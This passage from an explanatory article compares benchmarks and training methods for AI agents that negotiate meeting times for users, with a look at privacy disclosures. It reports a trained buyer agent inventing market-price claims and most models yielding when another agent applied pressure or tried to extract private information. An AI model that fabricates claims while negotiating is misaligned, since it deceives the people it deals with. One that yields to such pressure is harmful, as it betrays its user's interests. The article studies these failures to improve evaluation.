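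A second score, due diligence, helps distinguish skill from luck by measuring how often an agent did what a competent representative would do at each step, such as checking the calendar first and opening with the user's favourite slot. Microsoft calls a result "robust" if both scores are at least 0.5. It reports that every model had robust results in more than half of the calendar tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash had them in 90%.

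That is hard to reconcile with average scores below 0.5. If 90% of tasks score at least 0.5, the average must be at least 0.45, so it can stay below 0.5 only if most of those tasks score at or just above 0.5. Microsoft tested two sets of instructions and doesn't say whether both findings come from the same set. The safest conclusion is that the agents often got an acceptable slot but seldom the best one.

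The agents did worse against manipulation. When the other agent applied pressure or tried to extract private information, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with it on calendar tasks. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash ended up with substantially worse slots. Giving in this easily isn't considerate, because it benefits whoever pushes hardest.

### Training an agent to hold out

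Three months later, Hua, Huang and colleagues described SocialRL, a method for training agents to negotiate better for their users, in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train a small model (four billion parameters) on six kinds of negotiation, including the calendar tasks from SocialReasoning-Bench. The reward for a calendar task was the share of value that the benchmark measures.

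The small model scored 0.301 on calendar tasks before training and 0.540 after training on them. A version trained on all six kinds of task in turn reached 0.742, above the 0.702 of the much larger GPT-5.5. Some of that improvement came from training on other tasks, since the calendar score kept rising while the model practised dividing camping supplies and then a pool of books, hats and balls.

To see how calendar training had changed the agent's behaviour, Hua and colleagues compared the agent with a model trained only on price bargaining.

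| Result of calendar tasks | Without calendar training | With calendar training |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting scheduled | 92% | 74% |
| Best possible slot for the user | 16% | 38% |
| No value for the user | 63% | 35% |

The trained agent got better slots but booked fewer meetings. A task with no meeting counts as having no value for the user, so 26 of the 35 percentage points in the last row come from tasks that ended without a meeting.

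The reward helps explain this. An agent scores 0 whether it accepts its user's worst slot or fails to arrange a meeting, so it gains nothing by conceding at the end. The other person is much worse off without a meeting, because the user's worst slot is the other person's best. Someone who wanted to stay on good terms with a colleague would take the bad slot, or at least explain why not. The reward could reflect this by giving some credit for any meeting that both sides can attend.

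Training can also teach an agent to bluff. In one of the price-bargaining games, Hua and colleagues first trained the model to imitate example negotiations, then rewarded it for results. After the imitation stage, 29.6% of the buyer's messages cited market prices or similar items, up from 3.7%. The buyer had no such information, so it made up some of these claims. Hua and colleagues regard this as a limitation. They don't report the same behaviour in the calendar tasks, where the model learned from rewards alone. But the calendar reward depends only on the agreed slot, so it wouldn't penalise an agent for inventing a clash.

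Giving agents a procedure may do more to help them find a time than making them tougher. In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents private calendars and asked them to find 20 minutes when everyone was free. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 17% of cases when they conversed freely. Also keeping an organised record of which slots were still possible and which the group had rejected raised this to 36.5%. Adding a fixed sequence, from a broad search to specific proposals and then a vote, raised it to 62.5%. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-Plus improved by similar amounts. *MASBench* measured how often the agents found a time and how much text they exchanged, but not whom the time inconvenienced, so a procedure that always inconvenienced the same person could have scored just as well.

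### Two benchmarks, opposite answers

SocialReasoning-Bench scores an agent on the value it gets for its user. CalBench also measures the burden on the others and how evenly the extra burden is shared. Applying both sets of formulas to Ana's three slots shows how much these aims can differ. For Ana's share, a slot's value falls as its burden on her rises. For the other two columns, the schedule with the lowest total burden is Wednesday.

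| Slot | Ana's share of the value | Average excess cost | Average unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tuesday | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best slot by one standard is the worst by the other. Compared with Wednesday, Thursday lowers Ana's inconvenience by 2, raises Ben's by 3 and Chen's by 1, and leaves the fourth person's unchanged. The average change is an increase of 0.5. The four individual changes differ from that average by 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average deviation of 1.5.

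Wednesday gets a perfect fairness score even though Ana bears the whole burden, because CalBench compares each person's burden with what they would bear under the schedule with the lowest total burden, not with an equal share. If that schedule always inconvenienced the same person, the score would never show it. Tuesday would not rank first on either benchmark, although its largest individual burden is the smallest of any slot.

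SocialReasoning-Bench also leaves out much of what good scheduling involves. It gives the two people exactly opposite preferences, so every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Real colleagues often have a slot that both would prefer, and an agent that found it would do more for its user than one that won a hard bargain over the other slots, but the benchmark can't measure this. Microsoft acknowledges other gaps, including group meetings and people who deal with each other repeatedly.

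Still, each benchmark catches a failure that the other could miss. An agent that accepts the first proposal may produce a low total inconvenience by luck while ignoring what its user wants. An agent that always gets its user's preferred time may keep forcing other people to rearrange their afternoons. For meetings among colleagues, it makes sense to look for the lowest total inconvenience, limit how much any one person bears, and keep a running total if the group meets often. The agent can then argue for its user's preference among the remaining slots. With a limit of 2, Ana's agent would drop Thursday and could reasonably ask for Tuesday, when the group's total is only 1 higher than on Wednesday.

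### What people let an agent disclose

All of this requires people to let their agents reveal something about their week. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied which disclosures people find acceptable. They showed 169 American participants scenarios, drawn from a pool of 60, in which someone shares sensitive information. Each participant took the part of the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. Some were told that the sender had written the message, and others that the sender's AI agent had written and sent it automatically.

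For each scenario, participants accepted or rejected nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identification. In one scenario, the least revealing version mentioned that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing version gave her name, the park where she jogged and the support group she attended. The study collected 1,650 sets of answers.

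People were less willing to accept messages that identified someone when the sender was an AI agent. But when a message was about a third person and didn't identify anyone, recipients were more willing to accept a detailed version from an AI agent than from a human. Participants' answers also depended on their role, so a sender's view of what is acceptable is a poor guide to what the person concerned would accept.

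The scenarios were hypothetical and deliberately sensitive, and none tested how people feel about disclosing how hard it would be for them to move a meeting. Guo and colleagues' results still suggest how an agent could report that difficulty. If Dana's agent has said only that Thursday would be very hard to change, and Chen asks why the group isn't meeting then, Ana's agent can answer that one person would find Thursday very hard to change. In a group of four, Chen may guess who it is, but he won't learn the reason.
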